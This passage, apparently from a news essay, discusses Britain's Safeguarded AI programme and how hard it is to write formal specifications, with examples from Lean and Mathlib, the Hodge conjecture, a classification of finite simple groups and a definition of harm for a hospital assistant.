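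Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since backed the idea with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. Writing enormous formal proofs by machine, which looked like a research dream in 2024, has advanced more than any other part of the idea. The Lean and Mathlib communities took about a day to certify the Riemann hypothesis, partly because experts had long agreed on a one-sentence statement of it. Other statements are harder to get right, even in pure mathematics. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The AI company Axiom's machine-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. A specification of harm for a hospital assistant would need definitions of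 injury, consent and neglect, the kind of everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff spent four decades trying to write down.
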